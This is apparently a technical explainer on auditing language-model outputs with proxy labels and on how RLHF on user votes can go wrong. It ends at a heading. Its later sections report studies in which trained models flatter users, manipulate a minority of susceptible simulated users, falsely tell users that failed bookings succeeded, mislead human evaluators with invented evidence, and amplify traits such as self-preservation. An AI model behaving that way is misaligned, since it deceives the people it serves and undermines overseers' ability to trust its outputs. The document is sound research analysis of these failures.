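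Allocating checks by confidence made the scores of most systems more accurate but did not improve the ranking. With 100 checks per system, it picked the wrong winner in 14.2 percent of trials, compared with 10.1 percent for proportional allocation. The ranking depends on errors in the differences between systems' scores, so a large error for one strong system can change the winner even if most other scores become more accurate. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation across score bins. The number of bins should suit the budget, since with 100 checks, five bins per group worked better than ten on one of their datasets.

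### Giving each item its own chance

*Adaptive checking* goes further and sets a separate probability of a check for each item. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) gives an item with features x a probability π(x) of being checked. It uses the doubly robust estimate from earlier, with the proxy label f as the prediction and a weight of 1/π(x) on each checked item's correction. Here the company knows the probabilities exactly because it chooses them, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the proxy is.

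With N items and trusted labels Y, the variance is

(1/N) · {Var(Y) + E[(Y − f)² · (1/π(x) − 1)]}.

The variance of the estimate is smallest when π(x), the chance of checking item x, is proportional to the square root of the item's expected squared error. An item with four times the expected squared error should therefore be twice as likely to be checked. For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès use the judge's uncertainty in place of the expected error. They make π(x) proportional to the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the judge's probability of "yes", so an answer with p = 0.5 is ten times as likely to be checked as one with p = 0.95. The company can update the rule as verdicts arrive, provided it fixes each item's chance before seeing that item's verdict.

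Leaving out the weights brings back selection bias. Suppose 90 percent of the routine answers and 50 percent of the medical ones above are correct, so the chatbot's true accuracy is 82 percent. The plain average of the 308 routine and 192 medical verdicts is about 75 percent, because medical answers are overrepresented in the audit. If the company has 10,000 answers, each routine verdict should represent 26 answers and each medical verdict about 10. Weighting the verdicts this way brings the estimate back to 82 percent. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) extends the weighting to averages over pairs of items, such as how often the judge scores a correct answer above a wrong one. A pair counts only if the company has checked both items, so its weight is the product of the two items' weights.

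### When some chances are tiny

The weights cause trouble when the judge is confidently wrong. Suppose the judge is certain but wrong about 20 of 10,000 answers, and each of those 20 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being checked. In 98 percent of audits, the company checks none of the 20 and sees no sign of a problem. If it checks one, that answer's weight of 1,000 moves the estimate by 10 percentage points. These 20 answers alone add 1.4 points to the standard error, compared with 0.2 points if every answer had a 5 percent chance of being checked.

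Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the adaptive rule with a uniform one. If the mix is half uniform, every answer has at least a 2.5 percent chance of being checked, and no weight exceeds 40. Checking one of the 20 mistakes then moves the estimate by at most 0.4 points.

How much uniform sampling to mix with adaptive sampling depends on how well the judge's uncertainty predicts its errors. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) describes a survey on approval of a presidential candidate in which a predictor trained on little data made adaptive sampling less accurate than uniform sampling. The paper's method models the size of the errors, calculates the variance for each mixture and chooses the one with the lowest variance, with a further safeguard in case the error model is wrong. In large samples, this method is never worse than uniform sampling, as long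 as the estimated errors are accurate enough to find the best mixture.

Uniform sampling is a weak baseline, though. When Liu and colleagues adapted this method to their question-answering data, it beat its uniform-sampling version for 18 of 19 systems, but it beat checks allocated proportionally across ten score bins for only four. It also exceeded its budget of 250 checks in about 48 percent of runs, because it fixes only the expected number of checks.

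### Confidence-driven inference

In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) applied adaptive checking to texts annotated by the language model GPT-4o. They asked GPT-4o to annotate each text and then to give the probability that its annotation was right. As human labels came in, they trained a small model to predict GPT-4o's squared error from its stated confidence. They made each text's chance of getting a human label proportional to the square root of the predicted squared error. They also gave GPT-4o's annotations an adjustable weight λ, as in PPI++.

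They estimated five quantities from 5,480 online requests, 2,300 headlines on global warming and 2,000 news articles. The table shows the results with 500 human labels. Gains are increases in effective sample size over using only 500 randomly chosen human labels. Coverage is the share of 100 trials in which a 90 percent interval contained the value from the full dataset.

| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, uniform checks | Coverage, confidence-driven | Coverage, GPT-4o alone |
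|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 95% | 52% |
| Effect of words like "we" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 94% | 69% |
| Effect of words like "proven" on a headline's stance | 103% | 14% | 96% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 97% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 91% | 90% |

GPT-4o agreed with people most often on the headlines, but the effect estimated from its annotations alone was in the wrong direction. Its mistakes must have been related to the words under study, which a general agreement score does not measure.

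The version with uniform checks fixed λ at 1, so the comparison changes both how texts are chosen and whether λ is adjusted. Some of the advantage, especially where uniform checks did harm, may come from adjusting λ rather than from choosing better texts to check. The advantage was smallest for the two simple averages at the bottom of the table, which most closely resemble a company's accuracy estimate.

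### Groups whose views an AI predicts badly

On subjective questions, the company may want a separate figure for each group of people. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, adapted the approach to collect more human labels from the groups whose ratings a language model predicts worst. They used 1,000 ratings of how polite a message would be as an email from a colleague and 1,000 of how offensive one would be as a Reddit comment, with a budget of 200 human ratings for each task. After an initial random batch, a model predicted GPT-5.2's squared error from the rater's age, gender, race and education, and raters with a higher predicted error were more likely to be selected.

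People aged 50 and over were the hardest group to predict. Errors in the table are average distances from the group's true mean, in percentage points.

| | Politeness, uniform | Politeness, adaptive | Offensiveness, uniform | Offensiveness, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from people aged 50+ | 9.2 | 12.2 | 21.6 | 25.8 |
| Error, 50+ | 13.6 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals, 50+ | 85% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
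| Error, 18–34 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| Average error, three age groups | 6.4 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 6.0 |

Both versions did far better on offensiveness than GPT-5.2 alone, whose intervals contained the true value in 12 to 53 percent of cases, depending on the prompt. Asking it to answer as a member of the group gave only 13 percent. The benefit of adaptive selection is less certain because each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between 85 and 95 percent coverage is the difference between 17 and 19 successes.

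Mehrotra and colleagues present the method as helping the worst-predicted groups and acknowledge that it does not consistently improve the average. But predictions for younger people worsened too much for the drop in their ratings to be the cause, since they lost only about two of 87 ratings on offensiveness. A more likely cause is that the chances of selection also varied within each age group, for example by gender or education, and the unequal weights added noise.

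The selection rule also gives larger groups more labels, so it helps small groups less. To make every group's figure equally precise, a company should instead make each group's number of labels proportional to σ², regardless of group size. If errors were similar in all three age groups, each group would get about 67 of the 200 ratings, provided the pool contained that many from each.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

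So far the number of trusted labels has been fixed, but a developer can often buy fewer of them and more of the cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this trade-off for training. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer yes-or-no questions, first on weak labels from a much smaller model and then on correct labels. Each correct label cost 1 unit, and each weak label cost 0.1.

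| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that should be weak |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a small budget, the developer can't buy enough correct labels to teach the model the task, so many weak labels work better. With a large budget, the developer can afford enough correct labels, and weak ones only add errors. In between, a mixture is best. At a budget of 257, the best mixture is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, with about half the money spent on each kind. Buying correct labels for the questions on which the model was least certain after training on the weak labels raised accuracy from 77 to 79 percent at that budget, but did not help at the two larger budgets.

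Larger models needed fewer labels. On a test of general knowledge, GPT-4o-mini reached 92 percent accuracy with the minimum of 10 correct examples, so weak labels had no role. Mallen and Belrose argue that such models already encode most of the answers and that labels mainly specify the question. However, their prices leave out the 8,000 correct labels used to train the small model, far more than any of the budgets could have bought.

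A mixture also did better in Frankel and colleagues' later DPO experiment, where noisy labels plus correct labels for 5 percent of the pairs beat correct labels alone for 30 percent. The mixture is therefore better value if a noisy label costs less than about a quarter as much as a correct one, although labels with a consistent bias would be worth less than the randomly reversed labels in that experiment.

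For estimating an average, the best mixture follows from the earlier formula for the variance of PPI++. The best number of proxy labels per check, counting those on the checked items, is

√[ρ²/(1 − ρ²) × (price of a check / price of a proxy label)],

where ρ is again the correlation between proxy and trusted labels.

If the correlation is 0.59, as before, and a check costs 100 times as much as an AI verdict, the company should buy about seven verdicts per check. This costs 25 percent less than reaching the same precision with checks alone. If a check costs only 10 times as much as a verdict, the saving is 1 percent.

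### A second label on the same item

A developer buying cheap labels also has to decide whether to get another label for the same item or label a new one. For a plain average of ratings, a new item is usually better, because it averages out differences between items as well as between raters. Let b be the variance between items and w the variance between raters judging the same item. Two labels per item are better than one only if producing an item costs more than 2b/w times as much as a label. This can be true when each item is a long research report, but it rarely is for chatbot answers.

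The answer changes when the company corrects the proxy with a trusted sample. In the earlier example, the votes made 500 expert verdicts as informative as about 750, and votes on more answers would add almost nothing. If the company instead got a second vote on every answer, including the audited ones, and the two voters' errors were independent, averaging the two votes would give a better proxy and raise the 750 to about 985. So once proxy labels are plentiful, improving each one helps more than labeling more items. Users of a private chat can't vote on each other's answers, so the second opinion would have to come from a paid rater or an AI judge.

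A second label also helps when the company needs a correct verdict on each item, for example to decide which answers to remove. Suppose raters are independently right 80 percent of the time. The majority of three is right on about 90 percent of items, but the third label cannot change the result when the first two agree. Asking for a third label only when the first two disagree gives the same verdicts with an average of 2.32 labels per item.

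For training, Mallen and Belrose's results suggest using each weak label on a new item until more weak labels stop improving the model. After that, several cheap labels on the same item can replace a better one. The majority vote of five such labels is right 94 percent of the time, and at Mallen and Belrose's prices the five together cost half as much as one correct label.

All these gains shrink when raters make the same mistakes. If the two votes in the audit example had a correlation of 0.7, instead of the 0.35 that independent errors imply, the audit would be worth about 820 verdicts instead of 985. If the second opinion always matched the first, it would add nothing, and even adding a new item would help more.

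## When the model learns what raters approve instead of what is correct

Biased votes do more damage in training than in measurement. A wrong accuracy figure doesn't change the chatbot, but training on votes pushes it towards answers that raters approve, including those they approve by mistake. As training continues, its answers can get more approval without becoming more correct.

### Selecting for a flawed score

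Write the score that raters give an answer as

S = V + X,

where V is the answer's true quality and X is the part that merely pleases raters, such as flattery or a confident tone. Suppose the company generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. That answer will tend to have a high V, but it will also tend to have a high X. If V and X are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

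[Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))] · s.

With variances of 1 and 0.25, 80 percent of the apparent gain is real. With equal variances, only half of it is.

The best of 16 answers scores about 1.77 standard deviations above average. In the first case, approval rises by 1.97, of which 1.58 is quality and 0.39 is error that averaged zero before the selection. Choosing from more answers increases both parts in the same proportion, so approval exaggerates the progress, but quality keeps rising.

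Quality can fall if the things that please raters tend to make answers worse. With a covariance of c between V and X, the fraction becomes

(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c).

The fraction is negative when c is below −Var(V), which is possible only if the pleasing part varies more than quality does. For example, if quality has variance 1, the pleasing part has variance 4, and their correlation is −0.6, the fraction is about −0.08, so higher-scoring answers are slightly worse on average. A negative fraction is most likely on questions that raters cannot judge, where style accounts for most of the differences they notice.

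Heavy tails can also make quality fall, even if V and X are independent. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. For example, suppose V is normal with a variance of 1, and X is zero except in one answer in 1,000, which contains a trick worth 10 points.

| Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
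|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 1.4 |

Among 1,000 answers, at least one contains the trick 63 percent of the time, and then it wins however good the others are.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version of this for RLHF. If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high rewards with almost no more true quality than the starting model, despite the penalty for moving away from that model. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty keeps raising true quality. The reward models measured in the paper were consistent with light tails, though, according to the paper, future sources of reward may not be. The light-tailed result also requires independence, which fails when raters like an answer because of its error, as with the false but flattering answers in earlier examples.

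### How training amplifies agreement

Such answers are a case of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The flattering answer that 80 percent of raters preferred scored 1.39 higher in the reward model than the alternative. RLHF weights answers by exp(r/β), so a smaller penalty β increases the effect of this difference. If the starting model gives the flattering answer 20 percent of the time, ideal training raises this to 50 percent with β = 1, to 80 percent with β = 0.5 and to 98 percent with β = 0.25, so the model can flatter users more often than raters prefer flattery.

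Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, on a prompt containing a false belief, training increases agreement exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the starting model's agreeing answers than among its correcting ones. Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the penalty is strong, comparing the average rewards is enough, but when it is weak, a few agreeing answers with extreme rewards can reverse the result.

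Shapira and colleagues note that a model confident enough to ignore the user's belief should show almost no amplification. This protection weakens as the penalty β gets smaller. In the example above, a model that starts by flattering in 1 percent of cases reaches only 4 percent with β = 1, but 72 percent with β = 0.25.

Counting votes for agreement can give the wrong idea of what a reward model will learn, because the size of raters' preferences matters as well as their direction. Suppose that in nine of ten comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, 60 percent of raters prefer agreement, and in the tenth only 1 percent do. Agreement wins about 54 percent of all votes, but the average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, so the fitted reward slightly favours correction.

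Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This supports the theory, but the 30 to 40 percent figure is a rough guide because answers written to order may differ from a model's usual ones.

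User votes may be worse than paid ratings in this respect. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because that person shares any misconception in the prompt.

They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 1.39 would cancel the lead and keep flattery at 20 percent. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, because training can exploit the detector's mistakes just as it exploits the raters'. The developer also still needs trusted labels to identify which beliefs are false, since otherwise the penalty would punish the model for agreeing with users who are right.

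### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product involved GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account published the following week, and in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer one dated 2 May.

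The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different way of using the model's memory of past chats, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. Neither account gives the weight of the new reward or compares versions trained with and without it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem the votes caused.

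Before the release, OpenAI had three main sources of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like the update.
- Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model said that it felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

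OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The A/B tests measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of signal the new reward trained the model to optimize, so a good result was weak evidence that the model had improved. The testers' unease was less specific, but it did not depend on those votes.

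By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every chat. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle changes. In its earlier account, OpenAI had promised changes to training and more user control over the model's personality. It blamed too much focus on short-term feedback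 and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That may discourage flattery that users tire of, but users can be satisfied with a wrong answer. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop training on votes.

### What Meta found when it trained on hearts

Later in 2025, Han and colleagues at Meta reported a more detailed test of such training. Their classifier had predicted changes in the live rate of heart reactions very well for models that had not been trained to earn hearts. They then used it as a reward, training three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts. They tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

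| Weight on hearts | Change in live heart rate | Average helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

People often leave hearts at the end of a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The trained models therefore learned to end chats. Both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every message.

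Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4 and 16 percent. These percentages mean little, because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. The larger drop, 0.25 points, implies that raters would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 percent of the time, which is a moderate loss.

The classifier still predicted fairly well what users would do. Its average score rose by 18 and 33 percent for the two trained versions, both within the margins of error of the live results. The problem was that hearts and helpfulness had diverged, so predicting hearts more accurately would not have solved it. The classifier was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. They advise developers to check helpfulness and factual accuracy separately before releasing a model. They also suggest rewarding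 hearts only when an answer scores well on helpfulness, which resembles counting preference scores only for correct answers.

### Targeting a few susceptible users

An average over all users can hide what happens to a few of them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users, because testing harmful behaviour on real people would have been unethical. Language models played people who wanted emotional support, help with a booking, advice on a risky choice or an opinion on politics, and judged the chatbot's answers. The researchers repeatedly retrained an 8-billion-parameter model on this feedback. The model had been through safety training and almost always behaved well at the start.

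Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes when users rewarded this. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and the users could not see the failures. In the emotional-support conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of the users susceptible, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from cues in their descriptions and earlier messages, and it gave them harmful encouragement while treating the others appropriately.

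Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem because they did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. Scores often barely changed after training, and when 2 percent of users were susceptible, they did not differ from the original model's. At that rate, a random audit of 500 real conversations would include about 10 with susceptible users. If all 10 went badly, the average success rate would fall by only 2 points, which is about the audit's standard error. But experts who read the conversations could notice the 10 serious failures, which is a good reason to report the worst cases alongside the average.

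The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Adding examples from safety datasets did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data, but it improved benchmark scores. Removing conversations that an AI judge flagged as harmful helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to notice.

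The simulated users rewarded harmful answers by design, so the experiment does not show how many real people would. It shows that a model can learn to exploit this weakness even if it is rare, and Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users probably has it. They add that paid raters are harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about them. The model can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share.

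### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for such weaknesses in real people. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The researchers used two reward models for this task, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and one on Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, the model wrote a program and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because they had too few human ratings for programming, and people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

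They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each answer, and 10 programming students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each program. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before and after |
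|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. To calculate the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, Wen and colleagues used only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in that share does not come from a change in which questions the model failed.

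The evaluators were no less careful with the trained model's output. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their invented or selectively quoted evidence sounded more convincing. Its incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. The programming result is based on only 10 people and is the least certain statistically.

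Wen and colleagues also trained models using correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The likely cause is therefore the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Both 2024 experiments used small, long-outdated models, so their figures do not apply to current systems. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

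### Alignment tampering

In all these cases, something raters liked misled them. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed that training can also amplify a trait raters do not like. Raters compare answers the model has written, and they record which is better but not why. If the model's better answers also tend to mention a certain brand, raters will choose them for their quality, and the reward model may learn to favour the brand.

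For their main test, Hahm and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that, on some prompts, its good answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its poor answers did not. GPT-4.1 acted as the rater. When two answers were otherwise similar, it preferred the one without the word 79 percent of the time. Yet in 41 percent of the comparisons only the preferred answer contained the word, and in 0.1 percent only the rejected one did. When people judged such pairs, the figures were 36 and 1.3 percent. After RLHF or DPO, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19 to 100 percent.

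The researchers repeated the experiment with nine other traits, including brand promotion, sexist claims and self-preservation. All nine became more common when a reward model picked the best of several answers. When the researchers made the answers with and without the word equally good, this selection no longer made the word more common.

More accurate labels would not necessarily help. Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models that preferred answers without the word when the content was similar, and the word still became more common. Shapira and colleagues derived a condition that explains why: training makes any trait more common if answers with it earn higher rewards. Even a perfect measure of quality can therefore spread an unwanted trait if better answers tend to contain it. The developer has to measure the trait separately or train the model to write equally good answers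 without it.

Collecting new comparisons from the trained model eventually helped, because once nearly every answer contained the word, the word no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones. By the fifth round, the bias grew much more slowly, but answer quality also improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to resist misleading patterns kept the bias rate at or below 67 percent, but they improved quality much less. A detector that looked for separate clusters of high- and low-reward answers had a false positive rate of 56 percent, too high for practical use.

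Hahm and colleagues built the link between the word and quality into the model, and they say it is an open question whether such links arise naturally. Models without this link were much less affected. Training two of them on the biased comparisons raised the word's frequency from 10 to 21 percent in one and from 11 to 15 percent in the other. Despite the term "tampering", the effect does not require the model to intend it or any rater to misreport on purpose.

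### Why old corrections go stale

Training can also invalidate a correction that was accurate when the company estimated it. In the earlier audit of 500 answers, users upvoted 94 percent of the correct answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Suppose the company trains on user votes and the new model is still correct 58 percent of the time, but users now upvote 65 percent of its wrong answers. That increase is about as large as the one Wen and colleagues measured in their first reading test.

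| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote rate | 71% | 82% |
| Estimate using the old average error of 13 points | 58% | 69% |
| Estimate using the old error rates | 58% | 78% |
| True accuracy | 58% | 58% |
| Gap between approval and correctness | 13 points | 24 points |

The company would report a gain of 11 or even 20 points when nothing had improved. The second method does worse because it assumes raters still approve only 40 percent of wrong answers, so it attributes the whole increase in upvotes to correct answers.

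Reweighting the old audit may not help either, because the new model can give answers that the old one rarely gave. If one in 1,000 old answers contained a trick, an audit of 500 answers would have missed it 61 percent of the time, leaving no examples of it to reweight.

The company therefore needs to audit a new random sample of the new model's answers. With 200 new verdicts, it would measure the 24-point gap with a standard error of about 3.6 points. Including the uncertainty in the old gap, the 11-point increase has a standard error of about 4 points, so the audit would usually detect it. If approval has risen while correctness has stayed flat, the company has reason to stop training on the votes, or at least to give them less weight.

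A wider gap can also mean that users have changed, as they did on Chatbot Arena. The company can check this by collecting new votes on the old model's answers.

The audit must be harder to fool than the reward. Another three-minute review would have missed many of the errors in Wen and colleagues' reading task. On the programming problems, the full set of about 34 tests per problem caught faulty programs that had passed the evaluators' own tests. The company should also keep some audit labels out of training so that the model cannot learn their weaknesses.

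Even random errors in the audit can mislead the company if it uses the results to choose between models. Suppose it trains ten equally accurate versions and audits 500 answers from each, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The version with the best result will look, on average, about 3.4 points better than it is, because the company picked the luckiest of the ten. The company can get an unbiased figure by auditing the winner again on answers that played no part in the choice.

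## Raters who misreport on purpose

Training on votes can go wrong even when every rater is sincere, and some raters misreport on purpose. Some exaggerate a real preference so that the trained model suits them better. Others are attackers who want the model to say something false or harmful, such as a rumour about a company's shares, and vote for it without believing it. A developer can often remove the incentive to exaggerate by combining the votes differently. This works less well against an attacker, who may be the only person voting on the subject.

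### Exaggerating a real preference

Suppose five raters say how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The average and the median are both 5. If the developer uses the average, the rater who wants 8 can report 10 and raise the result to 5.4. If the developer uses the median, reporting 10 changes nothing, because the middle answer is still 5. This rater could move the median only by reporting less than 5, which would lower it, so the rater gains nothing by lying.

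The median does not protect against raters who open extra accounts. If the same rater opens two more accounts and reports 10 from each, the median rises to 6. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If a change benefits three raters by 1 point each and costs the other two 10 points each, the median effect is a gain of 1 point, although the group loses 17 points overall.

Raters who compare two answers cannot exaggerate by giving an extreme score such as 10, but they can choose their favorite more consistently than their real preference warrants. In the Bradley–Terry model, if a rater chooses one style 95 percent of the time instead of 73 percent, that style's estimated lead in score rises from about 1 to about 3.

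Raters can also help their preferred answer by ranking its main rival lower than they really would. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C, and everyone compares every pair. A wins 8 comparisons and B wins 7. If the two supporters of B pretend to prefer C to A, A's total falls to 6 and B comes first, although three of the five raters still prefer A to B. This way of counting wins is called the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that ordinary reward learning implicitly uses this count when raters' preferences depend on information the model doesn't have, and that raters can therefore benefit from misreporting.

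### Strategyproof training

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied whether a training method can remove the incentive to misreport. In their model, each of k raters has a reward function that is a weighted sum of known features of a response. An honest rater's votes follow the Bradley–Terry model with the rater's true weights, while a strategic rater votes as if the weights were different. A method is *strategyproof* if misreporting never gets a rater a better policy, judged by their true weights, whatever the other raters report.

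A small example from the paper shows that existing methods fail this test. The example has two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Rater 1 cares only about detail, and rater 2 only about warmth. The developer fits each rater's weights and picks the response with the highest total value.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Detail, warmth | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0 |
| True value to rater 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
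| True value to rater 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Total if rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If the raters vote honestly, the policy learns to give response A. If rater 1 votes as though warmth had a weight of −1, the policy learns to give B, and rater 1 gains 0.25 while rater 2 loses 0.5. MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the value for the least satisfied rater, can be manipulated in a similar way, because a rater can gain influence by seeming less satisfied.

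In the worst case, a single rater who misreports can destroy nearly all the value. Suppose ten raters each gain 1 point from response A, and an eleventh gains 0.01 from response B, which is worthless to the others. B also has an unusual layout that nobody cares about. If the eleventh rater votes as though the layout were worth slightly more than 10 points, B wins, and the total value falls from 10 to 0.01. The example depends on the ten honest raters having mild preferences, a tenth as strong as the method allows a rater to express. If they cared as much as the eleventh rater pretends to, A would still win.

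Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that, without further assumptions, every deterministic strategyproof method must either obey one fixed rater or ignore all but two of the possible responses. They treat each response as a candidate in an election, so that a strategyproof training method becomes a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, a voting rule that can elect any of three or more candidates and never rewards lying must always follow the same voter. A method that chooses at random can only mix rules that each obey one rater or consider only two responses.

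Following only one rater's preferences can greatly reduce the total value to all raters. Suppose that rater values response A at 1 and response B at just under 1, while 99 others value B at 1 and A at almost nothing. A method that follows the first rater chooses A, for a total value of about 1, when B would have given about 100. In general, with k raters, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible value in the worst case. The loss is much smaller when raters mostly agree.

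### The median method and its cost

To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the policy can set each feature independently of the others. In the example, the chatbot could then be as detailed as rater 1 wants and as warm as rater 2 wants, and neither would need to lie. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's votes, with a margin of error.
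2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

If the developer knew the weights that raters wanted to report, the method would be exactly strategyproof. Only the sign of the median decides whether the policy uses more or less of a feature, and a rater who lies can only change that sign to the one they don't want. With a limited number of comparisons, errors in the estimated weights leave some room for manipulation. The gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. The guarantee is weaker if the options a rater compares rarely differ in some feature.

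The method's shortfall from the best possible policy has an upper limit of the form

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n),

leaving out constants and how well the data cover the best policy. The second term grows with the number of raters. To keep it steady with ten times as many raters, each of them has to label 100 times as many comparisons. This factor of k remains in the limit even if all the raters want the same thing, although the limit may exaggerate the actual loss.

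The first term comes from using the median instead of the average. It shrinks with more raters only if the median and the average converge, which they may not. If 60 percent of raters give warmth a weight of 1 and 40 percent give it −4, the median is 1 and the average is −1, however many raters there are. The method would make the chatbot as warm as possible, although total value would be highest with no warmth at all.

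These results apply to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and Kleine Buening and colleagues leave more complex rewards to future work. Real features also conflict, since a shorter answer usually has less detail. The method needs many votes from each identified rater, so it suits a paid workforce better than users who vote once a month. The definition considers only one liar at a time, so it does not rule out gains for a group that coordinates its votes.

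### One user's votes in LLM Hypnosis

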